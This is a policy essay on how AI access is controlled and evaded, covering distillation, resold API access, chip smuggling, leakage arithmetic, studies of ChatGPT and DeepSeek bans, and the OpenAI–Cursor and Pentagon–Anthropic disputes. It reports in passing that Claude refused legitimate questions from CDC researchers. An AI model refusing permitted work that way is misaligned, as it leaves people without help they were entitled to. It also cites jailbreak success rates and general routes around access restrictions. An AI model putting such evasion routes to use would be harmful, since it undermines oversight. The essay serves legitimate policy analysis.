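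A model-hosting site has more power before a model spreads. A law could require the site to see safety test results before listing a model above some level of capability. This would influence developers who want the site's large audience. Companies seem less likely to restrict models voluntarily. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, publicised the July letter against restricting open models, and Hugging Face signed it. Nvidia profits when people buy chips to run such models.

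### Distillation

A company that distils a hosted model needs the controlled interface only until it has collected enough answers to train its own model. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, are enough to distil the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller one. It also thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

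In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. After Kimi K3 appeared, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article argues that K3's weak cyber results support the accusation. Those results could come from learning from a model whose safeguards withheld answers about cyberattacks, but they could also mean that Moonshot did little work in that area.

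Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who had visited Moonshot, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation contributed to the model "at most to a relatively small degree", if at all. He credited Moonshot with scaling up known methods well. Anthropic has the better evidence about what its customers requested because it holds the logs, but it cannot tell from them how much the answers improved a rival's model.

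Epoch AI's estimate falls between these positions. It suggests that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for training several times over, which is a large gain but probably not enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage. Small copies also lose much of the original's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a test of difficult science questions, while versions distilled into models with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 49.1 and 33.8 per cent. Models usually also need to learn from their own trial and error to reason well, which takes more computing power.

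Providers can respond at the gateway with rate limits and with screening like Fable's. Epoch AI notes that companies could also reserve their strongest models for selected customers, but this would shut out many honest customers. The law offers less help because it is unsettled whether copyright covers models. @IT reports that developers therefore complain of breached terms of service.

### Resold access and foreign services

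A reseller passes other people's requests through its own account, so the provider checks only the reseller. The customer pays the reseller a margin and trusts it with their data. Resale is hard to measure because a reseller can look to the provider like a software company serving many clients. If Epoch AI is right about MiniMax, the total leakage was substantial. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, so MiniMax's requests must have come through a foreign subsidiary, a reseller or some other route around the regional restrictions.

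A law could go further than providers' own limits on resale by requiring resellers to identify their customers, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024 for foreign resellers of American cloud services. This would work against companies with something to lose, but a small reseller whose account is closed can try to open another.

Customers can also go openly to a foreign provider. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* cites tests in which an average task cost $2.75 with Fable, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable system. In May 2026 OpenRouter's customers used models from the top American and Chinese laboratories about equally. In June their use of American models rose by two-thirds and their use of Chinese ones tripled. According to the article, unpredictable American decisions about access to models such as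 Fable are helping to drive customers to Chinese alternatives. The order that closed Fable also came in June, but price and new releases could explain much of the change.

These services have gatekeepers too. Moonshot can refuse customers of its API, and the Chinese government can put pressure on Moonshot, so a customer who switches to it moves from one government's reach to another's. If the model is open-weight, almost any cloud company can host it, and the customer can avoid Moonshot as well.

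That second route may become harder. @IT reports that developers now wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its parameters, and that their reasons have shifted from safety reviews towards business. Moonshot's licence terms are stricter for Kimi K3 than for K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8-Max model. Officials in Washington have discussed putting the makers of Chinese models on trade blacklists, which could deter American customers but would not stop anyone else from using the services.

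### Diverted chips

Chip smugglers avoid the check on sales by concealing the real buyer or destination. The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that uses chips in Southeast Asian data centres to provide computing power to Chinese customers. According to the Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singapore's police. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

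An investigation published in October 2025 alleged that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* also cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the June listing. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, and Nvidia says the Commerce Department had allowed it to ship to Megaspeed. The official statement in November 2026 announced no charges against Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether equipment went on to other countries.

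Chinese companies could lawfully rent many chips that stayed in Malaysia, at least on the usual reading of the rules before November 2026, but sending the same chips to China without a licence would have been illegal. Large payments from Chinese customers therefore do not by themselves prove smuggling.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Southeast Asian company ordered $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers, of which at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. Assuming a server with eight H100s costs $300,000, $510 million would buy about 13,600 chips. Used together at 40 per cent of top speed, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks. A restricted company at the November threshold of 758 H100s would need about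 a year to do the same.

Other schemes have been much smaller. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* describes a case in which about 400 older chips reached China before the authorities stopped two further shipments. Detected cases don't show how many chips are smuggled in total, but they suggest that large buyers can obtain meaningful quantities through smuggling if they accept higher prices, delays and the risk of prison. The American government said in November that it had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. It has also made sellers check data centres' customers more closely, and location checks built into chips could help find missing ones.

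NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies. The American government alleged that Moonshot was using Nvidia chips in Asian data centres, and Moonshot reportedly sought access through European ones. Pressure in one region may just move demand to another.

### Chinese-made chips and cheaper training

A Chinese company that uses chips made in China does not need an American seller or a foreign data centre. The main obstacles are the quantity and performance of those chips. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that China was behind in making AI chips and would struggle to expand production quickly, so it doubted that the overall gap between American and Chinese AI would narrow much within two or three years. It was less sure about the longer term. In response, the United States restricts sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese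 chipmakers, and senators have proposed compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match its limits. These restrictions could slow Chinese production, but they also give China more reason to develop its own machines.

Developers can also get more from the chips they have. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5, released the previous August, is more than eleven times as high. Yet K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150. K2.5's estimated training compute is also below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

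Much of this saving comes from following others' work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders can also copy efficient methods and apply them to far more chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI doubts that better methods can fully make up for such a difference. Cheaper training is therefore more useful for matching existing capabilities than for surpassing them.

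A regulator can respond by lowering its compute threshold, which would cover more harmless developers, or by judging models on their tested abilities. Ansari points out that training thresholds have another weakness, because a developer can often get better results from a modestly trained model by giving it more computing power when it runs. The November rule on rented chips partly accounts for this by covering both training and running models.

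### The hardware a large model still needs

Open-weight models are free to download, but the best ones are too large for most people to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives Kimi K3's size as about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla's recommended set-up for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips, while another recommendation starts at eight of Nvidia's newest chips and adds machines for heavy use. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, says most people who have K3 cannot run it.

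Smaller open models trail by more. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best for a single chip scored 23 below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models on consumer hardware matched the leading models within a year. The four-month lag therefore applies mainly to people who can use a data centre, while somebody who wants to avoid every gatekeeper, including cloud companies, may face a lag closer to a year.

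This strengthens the case for controlling chips, especially to restrain anyone who wants to offer a strong model to millions of people. Such a service needs many clusters, which its operator has to buy or rent from companies that keep records and answer to some government. A small group with a single job needs far less computing power. AISI estimates that a long run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, which almost anyone can afford, and a cloud company may be the only one left in a position to notice it. A foreign data centre could also rent a Chinese company enough computing power to run Kimi K3 and stay under the November threshold, since 64 of Nvidia's B300 chips total about 3.5 million TPP, less than a third of that threshold.

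## Whether incomplete control is still worth having

People can get round every control described so far, whether by downloading a model, buying access from a reseller or smuggling a chip. The condition of tolerable leakage concerns how much governed activity can escape a control before the control's burdens outweigh its benefits.

Lessig faced a similar objection about the internet, where skilled users could get past almost any barrier. He answered that a rule can work without working perfectly. *Lessig's Thesis*, a Stanford course project that summarises his theory, calls regulation "a numbers game". Even criminal law never achieves full compliance, so lawmakers aim to shift how people generally behave.

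The opposing claim is that for some harms, one failure is enough to cause them. Suppose 20 groups want a model's help with a biological weapon, and the provider's checks have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each group. On average only two groups get help instead of 20, which is a success by Lessig's standard. But if the groups' chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets help is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. To lower that to 10 per cent, the checks would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of stopping each group.

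The value of an incomplete control depends on how likely harm is once the control has failed. A leaked file may do nearly all its damage at once, but a group that gets advice still has to obtain materials, make the weapon and avoid the police. If only one in 100 groups that get help would succeed, the probability of at least one attack is about 18 per cent without the checks and 2 per cent with them. In this example, the checks remove most of the danger even though they almost certainly let somebody through. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so disagreements about such controls are often about how hard the later steps are.

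### Five aims and the leakage each tolerates

A regulator may want a control to do one or more of five things.

| Aim | What success means | How much leakage it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Forbidden users never get the capability | Almost none if one copy can supply everyone, more if each use does separate harm |
| Delay | Forbidden users get it later | Little during the period that matters, any amount afterwards |
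| Higher cost | Getting round the control takes more money, skill or risk | A lot, if the people who get round it really pay more |
| Knowledge of who does what | Providers or officials can see most of the activity | A lot, unless the most worrying users are the ones missing |
| Ability to assign blame | Investigators can trace a harmful act to somebody | A lot across all cases, but none in the case under investigation |

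The share of activity that escapes monitoring can be a misleading measure of success, because it also matters who leaves. A provider that loses half its users to unmonitored models still learns a great deal about how people use AI. If it loses only 1 per cent but they include every serious criminal, its records mostly describe innocent people.

Denying access can also conflict with monitoring use. A provider that closes a suspicious account can no longer see what its owner does next. When Claude Fable 5 passed a request to a weaker model instead, Anthropic kept the customer and a record of the request. This is worse for denying access, since the customer can try again, but better for monitoring. A regulator who judges a control only by how many people it turns away will overlook the information lost when accounts are closed.

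### A simple formula for the fall in use

For controls meant to reduce an activity, a rough estimate of the effect is:

**fall in use = share covered by the gate × share of blocked users who do not switch**

Suppose 100,000 people use a service and 80,000 of them have to pass through the gate, which turns them all away. If 60 per cent of those 80,000 find another route, 48,000 carry on and 32,000 stop, so use falls by 32 per cent. Extending the gate to all 100,000 people would raise the fall to 40 per cent. Closing enough alternatives to halve the share who find another route would reduce use by more, 56 per cent, even with coverage still at 80 per cent.

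The formula assumes that people who switch use the alternative as much as they used the original, and that blocked users behave alike. It also measures use rather than harm. Someone who switches may do less damage if the alternative is slower, or more if it lacks safeguards.

### Blocking one pirate site and blocking 53

When Congress considered filtering domain names in 2011, engineers predicted users would go elsewhere. Britain tried a similar method soon afterwards. Courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98 per cent of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and 53 in November 2014. The pirated films stayed online, but the providers stopped directing customers to the listed sites.

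Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, measured the effects of Britain's blocks on piracy sites with records from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. The blocks affected nearly everyone in Britain at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. The researchers therefore compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who rarely had, expecting the blocks to change the frequent visitors' behaviour most.

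After the 2012 block, visits to The Pirate Bay fell by 80 to 95 per cent. The heaviest users went from 231 visits a month to 12, but their monthly visits to other torrent sites, which help people share files, rose from 80 to 103. They also visited sellers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, slightly more often. The block produced no lasting rise in the use of paid streaming sites.

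In these raw averages, the heaviest users replaced only about a tenth of their lost visits with visits to other torrent sites. The comparison is rough because one visit can lead to several downloads and some users may have moved to sites the researchers did not track. Still, the block may have reduced visits to pirate sites without achieving the film companies' goal of making people pay.

Blocking many sites worked better. The researchers had individual records for 24,620 people for the 2014 block. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 88 per cent, and the affected users visited paid streaming sites 7 to 12 per cent more. Some people who had not visited a paid site in the previous three months apparently began to subscribe. The results for the 19 sites blocked in 2013 were similar. Visits to unblocked pirate sites also fell after the 2014 block, but they had already been falling among heavy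 users, so the researchers did not claim to know how much of the decline the block caused.

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding and learning to use a new site. Someone who loses one pirate site probably knows another, but after losing dozens they have to search among unfamiliar sites that may carry malware, and a subscription starts to look easier. In the formula's terms, blocking many sites at once covers more of the activity and makes people less likely to switch.

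Earlier studies that Danaher and colleagues review fit this explanation. A Dutch block of The Pirate Bay produced no lasting fall in piracy, and when German authorities closed the linking site Kino.to, new ones replaced it. The closure of Megaupload, which stored the pirated files itself, raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent.

The film industry has an interest in these findings. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018), in a draft of the same study, disclosed that their research centre received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America and said that nobody outside the team had editorial control. Danaher told TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever the results. The study also found that the most prominent block did not increase legal viewing, which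 makes the work more credible because that result did not suit the donor.

A company that loses access only to Claude is in much the same position as a Pirate Bay user in 2012, because it probably knows of another good model. A rule that covered all the leading hosted models would be more like the block of 53 sites. Companies could still turn to open-weight models, though running one is harder than visiting a pirate site.

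### Programmers without ChatGPT

In April 2023 Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Researchers studied how the sudden ban affected programmers' work. They used public records from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in neighbouring or similar countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by following more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the likelihood of releasing software fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Google searches about VPNs jumped in Italy on the first working day, and more people used a form of the anonymity network Tor that is hard to block. Kreitmeir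 and Raschky concluded that Italians quickly found ways round the ban but lost work time doing so.

The halving is in a rare event, since only about 2.4 per cent of these users published a release on an average day. Their total activity on GitHub did not fall measurably. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced this paper, used data on more than 36,000 people, added Spain and measured output more broadly. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing reported problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these programmers had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

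Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found a different result over a longer period. They tracked 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced coding output by 6.4 per cent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. Beginners lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a window of four working days on each side of the ban was too short, because software projects go through repeated cycles of design, testing and correction.

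The longer study is better evidence about the harm the ban caused, but none of these papers measured how many Italians kept using ChatGPT. The rise in VPN searches shows that some people looked for a way round the ban, but not what share found one. If almost everyone had, output would probably not have stayed lower on average for four weeks. Bonabi and colleagues also tested whether VPNs or rival chatbots could have distorted their estimates and thought this unlikely.

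### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI's restrictions on ChatGPT provide a longer test of incomplete control. The company did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and early users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT in scientific papers posted online before formal review. They asked ChatGPT to polish thousands of older abstracts, then trained software to tell the originals from the polished versions, partly by ChatGPT's frequent use of words such as "delve".

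By August 2023, when most Chinese people could not yet use a domestic chatbot, the software estimated that scientists had used ChatGPT on about 22 per cent of papers from China, against 11 per cent from countries with legal access. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, before it had a major competitor, use did not differ significantly between permitted and restricted countries, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small delay.

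A restriction could have reduced Chinese scientists' use and still left it high, because they may have wanted help with English more than others did. Bao and colleagues therefore compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and found that use was still no lower in the restricted countries. Bao and colleagues point to a trade in ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and relay servers that appeared soon after the launch.

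The method detects ChatGPT's style rather than ChatGPT itself, and only in the summaries of papers. Scientists in permitted countries may have used ChatGPT more for other tasks. Scientists also have unusually strong reasons to write good English, so the result may not apply to shopkeepers or civil servants. Still, it is strong evidence that the restriction failed to deny ChatGPT to this group. It doesn't show how much money and effort Chinese scientists spent to get access, so it is little evidence of whether the restriction increased either.

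### What has changed since 2023

These studies describe a market that no longer exists. In 2023, someone in China needed a borrowed phone number to use ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added checks on identity, location and ownership, so fewer people should be able to get round the restrictions on the same model.

Fewer people now need to get around a ban. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, its competitors were new, and switching mostly meant finding a hidden way to reach ChatGPT. A customer who is refused service can now openly use one of many other hosted services or download a model a few months behind the best. The switching rates of 2023 are therefore not even a rough guide to 2026.

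Losing access probably also does more harm now. The programmers in the Italian studies could ask a chatbot questions and copy its code, while many programmers now hand whole tasks to agents. The eighteen days without Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would make a good test of this, although Anthropic's other models kept running and would have reduced the effect.

### Bans on DeepSeek

More recent bans concern DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority asked what the company did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. The authority found that the website still worked in Italy and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The order was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*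 (Christakis and Raj, 2026).

Some researchers conclude that regulation kept DeepSeek's share of Western markets low, while its downloads worldwide grew by 960 per cent in nine months. Bans may explain the low share, but there are other possible causes. Westerners could already use ChatGPT and its American rivals, and many had heard warnings about sending data to China. A better test would compare how DeepSeek's use changed after January 2025 in Italy, which banned it that month, and in a similar country without a ban. No published study appears to have done this.

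South Korea's measure was easier to get around but achieved more. PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's apps were removed from the country's Apple and Google stores in February 2025, after the company agreed to work with the privacy regulator. People could still use the website, according to Nover's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. Within ten weeks DeepSeek had let users opt out of having their data used for training, stopped sending data to another Chinese company and resumed full service. The formula doesn't capture this kind of success, because the regulator wanted DeepSeek to treat its users better, not to have fewer of them. Christakis and Raj think the company cooperated partly because the regulator had a record of tough enforcement.

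Control can depend heavily on other gatekeepers, such as app stores. Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the DeepSeek app as illegal content, and both declined, according to Christakis in *DeepSeek and the China data question*.

DeepSeek also released its models for anyone to download, so an Italian company can run one on its own servers despite the ban. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the ban's aim. Italy wanted to protect personal data, and a locally run model sends none to DeepSeek. But if a government wanted to stop people using the model for crime, the downloaded copy would be the more serious gap. American government testers found that DeepSeek's models complied with 94 to 100 per cent of plainly malicious requests when attacked with well-known jailbreaks, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for American models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets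 to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) accordingly recommends separate rules for remote services and locally run models.

### Determined users and ordinary ones

The average in the formula does not show which users stop. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 users are determined to do harm and 99,000 are ordinary, and the gate again covers 80 per cent of each group. If 60 per cent of blocked ordinary users switch but 95 per cent of determined ones do, the gate stops 31,680 ordinary users and 40 determined ones, or 792 ordinary users for each person the rule was meant to stop. Total use falls by nearly a third, but use by determined users falls by only 4 per cent.

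The best reply is to have the gate block only requests for the dangerous capability. If only 2 per cent of ordinary users ever make such a request, the gate shuts out about 634 ordinary users instead of 31,680. It still stops the same 40 determined users, if they all ask for the capability. This is the case for screening requests about exploits rather than checking everybody's passport, although screening also stops some harmless work.

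Defenders of broad controls can also dispute the switching rates. Many people who cause harm are opportunists who would give up at the first obstacle, and even committed offenders may depend on something they cannot replace. The sellers of counterfeit software wanted to carry on after they lost their banks, but could not without card payments.

Controls may also encourage substitutes, so that more blocked users switch over time. If the share who switch rises from 60 to 80 per cent as alternatives improve, the fall in use shrinks from 32 to 16 per cent. In early 2025, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) suggested that a stricter policy at OpenAI could push people towards open models from outside the West. That was speculation, but DeepSeek's market share by country is consistent with it. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft estimates that give DeepSeek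 89 per cent of the market in China, 56 per cent in Belarus and 43 per cent in Russia. American companies restrict or refuse service in these countries, so DeepSeek faced little American competition there.

The pattern does not prove that the restrictions created DeepSeek's success. China has long promoted its own technology companies, and China and Russia might have favoured a non-American service anyway. Substitutes also take time to develop, and a control can be worth having until they arrive. But the provider still loses a customer it could have watched, and the restriction may divert revenue from a more careful company. Christakis and Raj point out that keeping DeepSeek out of Europe may also leave European companies more dependent on American providers.

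### What a few months are worth

Delaying access to new AI capabilities is the aim that interface controls can most plausibly achieve, since open-weight models eventually catch up. The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with the time. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers get a comparable model five months after defenders. If defenders repair 15 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed about 56 per cent (1 − 0.85⁵) by then. If they repair only 3 per cent a month, they will have fixed about 14 per cent, and the delay will mostly have postponed the attacks.

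These rates are invented, and the real ones vary widely. A large cloud company can update its own servers within days, while a hospital may run the same medical equipment for years. Repairs can also help attackers, who may compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not updated. Delay is even less valuable against dangers for which no defence is ready, unless governments use the time to develop one.

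The argument also holds only if defenders get access before attackers get round the controls. This is why Claude Mythos went first to organisations that defend computer systems. Hugging Face, by contrast, could not get help from hosted models during the July attack. If approval takes defenders three of the five months, they have only two left. Fixing 15 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, they will fix 28 per cent in total instead of 56.

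## Who holds the controls, and who can overrule them

A company that gives defenders early access to a model can also take that access away, and a government with authority over the company can overrule it. The more effective a control point is, the more it matters who decides what it blocks and who can make them reconsider.

### A coding tool and its supplier

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI models from several companies. Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to the program. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explained that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. After Musk bought Twitter, it broke a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's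 terms. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. Musk's admission concerned distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, so Cursor's access would end on 12 November, 76 days after the announcement. Until then, Cursor would keep the existing models but receive no new ones.

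On 12 November OpenAI extended the access without setting a new end date (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the program, now called Grok Build, and adds the more capable Astra models. OpenAI said the deal includes stronger protections covering how SpaceX uses the models and their outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Neither company has described those protections, so outsiders cannot judge whether they address OpenAI's complaint.

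OpenAI had a good reason to distrust this customer, since Musk had admitted the kind of misuse it feared. Cursor also had alternatives. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of its users' traffic, and developers could have kept using them in the program with their own API keys. But he also said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", as quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, so cutting off Cursor could have both enforced its terms and hurt a competitor. No independent body examined which motive mattered more.

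Cursor had little prospect of a successful legal appeal. A court could have considered whether OpenAI had followed the contract, but the contract allowed cancellation, and American competition law seldom obliges a company to supply a rival. OpenAI usually gives customers six months' notice when it retires a widely available model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), but Cursor was to get less than half that. A 2019 European regulation required online marketplaces and app stores to give business users 30 days' notice and written reasons before closing their accounts, and most had to offer a way to complain. The regulation did not cover ordinary contracts for model APIs, but a similar rule for model providers would be easy to write.

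SpaceX negotiated a reversal. It had just spent $60 billion on the product, and OpenAI had its own reasons to keep a popular sales channel. A two-person company with the same contract would have received the same notice but had much less to bargain with.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

A government can be a customer too, and it has powers that SpaceX does not. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce these contractual limits.

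In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. It argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

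Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree to supply Claude without the limits. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under two procurement laws.

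The Pentagon's best argument is that the military, rather than its supplier, should decide how to use its tools. Commanders answer to elected officials, and Congress and the courts can check them, but nobody elected Anthropic. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the August ruling in Anthropic's favour neglected the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A commander who relies on Claude needs to know before an operation begins whether the company will object.

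Anthropic could reply that any supplier may refuse to sell its product for a job the product cannot do safely. The Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said it had many other vendors. By that reasoning, the Pentagon only needed to end the contract, and its further measures punished Anthropic for refusing.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two determinations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the first law, which concerns the risk that an adversary may compromise a national security system. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum, completed after two of the three challenged actions. The memorandum relied on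 a claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to deployed models, which the government had since dropped.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second determination by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law it was made under, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations even if the company could not alter the model afterwards. It also held that the Pentagon had skipped a mandatory procedure, but that this had not harmed Anthropic. The majority concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public views on AI safety.

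The majority relied on two pieces of evidence, described in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026): Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. The first is weak because the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The second supports the Pentagon more directly because the company was objecting to something the military might do. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law, like the first, required malicious intent.

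The California injunction still blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. This makes some sense, since a government ordinarily chooses its suppliers but has no general right to decide whom they trade with. Anthropic still gets only partial relief in practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observed that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for contractors that rely on Anthropic's models. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, but many may drop it sooner to be safe.

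The appeals ruling could affect other companies in two ways. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that agencies can now use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. The court's treatment of the skipped procedure may matter as much, because a duty to hear a company first protects it very little if officials can ignore the duty and still win in court.

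On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

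The dispute also shows the limits of a provider's own rules. Anthropic can close a small customer's account in minutes, but it had only a contract to restrain its most powerful customer, and it lost heavily by insisting on it. Other providers have probably noticed. The company puts its losses in the billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), though no court has assessed that figure.

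### Countries behind other countries' gates

Anthropic could at least sue in its own country's courts. A government whose citizens use foreign models on foreign chips usually has no one it can give orders to. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) mapped this dependence with a census of the places where the largest cloud companies rent out AI chips. It calls countries that host the powerful chips needed to train models the "Compute North", and those that host chips better suited to running finished models the "Compute South". The rest, which have no AI chips in these public clouds, are "Compute Deserts".

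The classification matters for regulation because a government can inspect data centres on its own territory. A country in the North could require a data centre to report large training runs. One in the South could at most regulate how companies run finished models there, and a country classed as a desert could do neither. In a later count, published by *The New York Times* in June 2025, the same Oxford group found large AI data centres in only 32 countries.

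The study counted public clouds, so it left out chips that governments, universities and companies keep for themselves. Hosting chips also gives a country less power than the map suggests, because the building, the cloud company and the chip supplier may each be subject to a different government. Malaysia can inspect the data centre in Johor, but since November the operator has needed an American licence to rent more than a modest number of its chips to a Chinese company. In 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres. These would give European governments more to inspect, but if the centres use American chips, the American government will still influence the chip supply.

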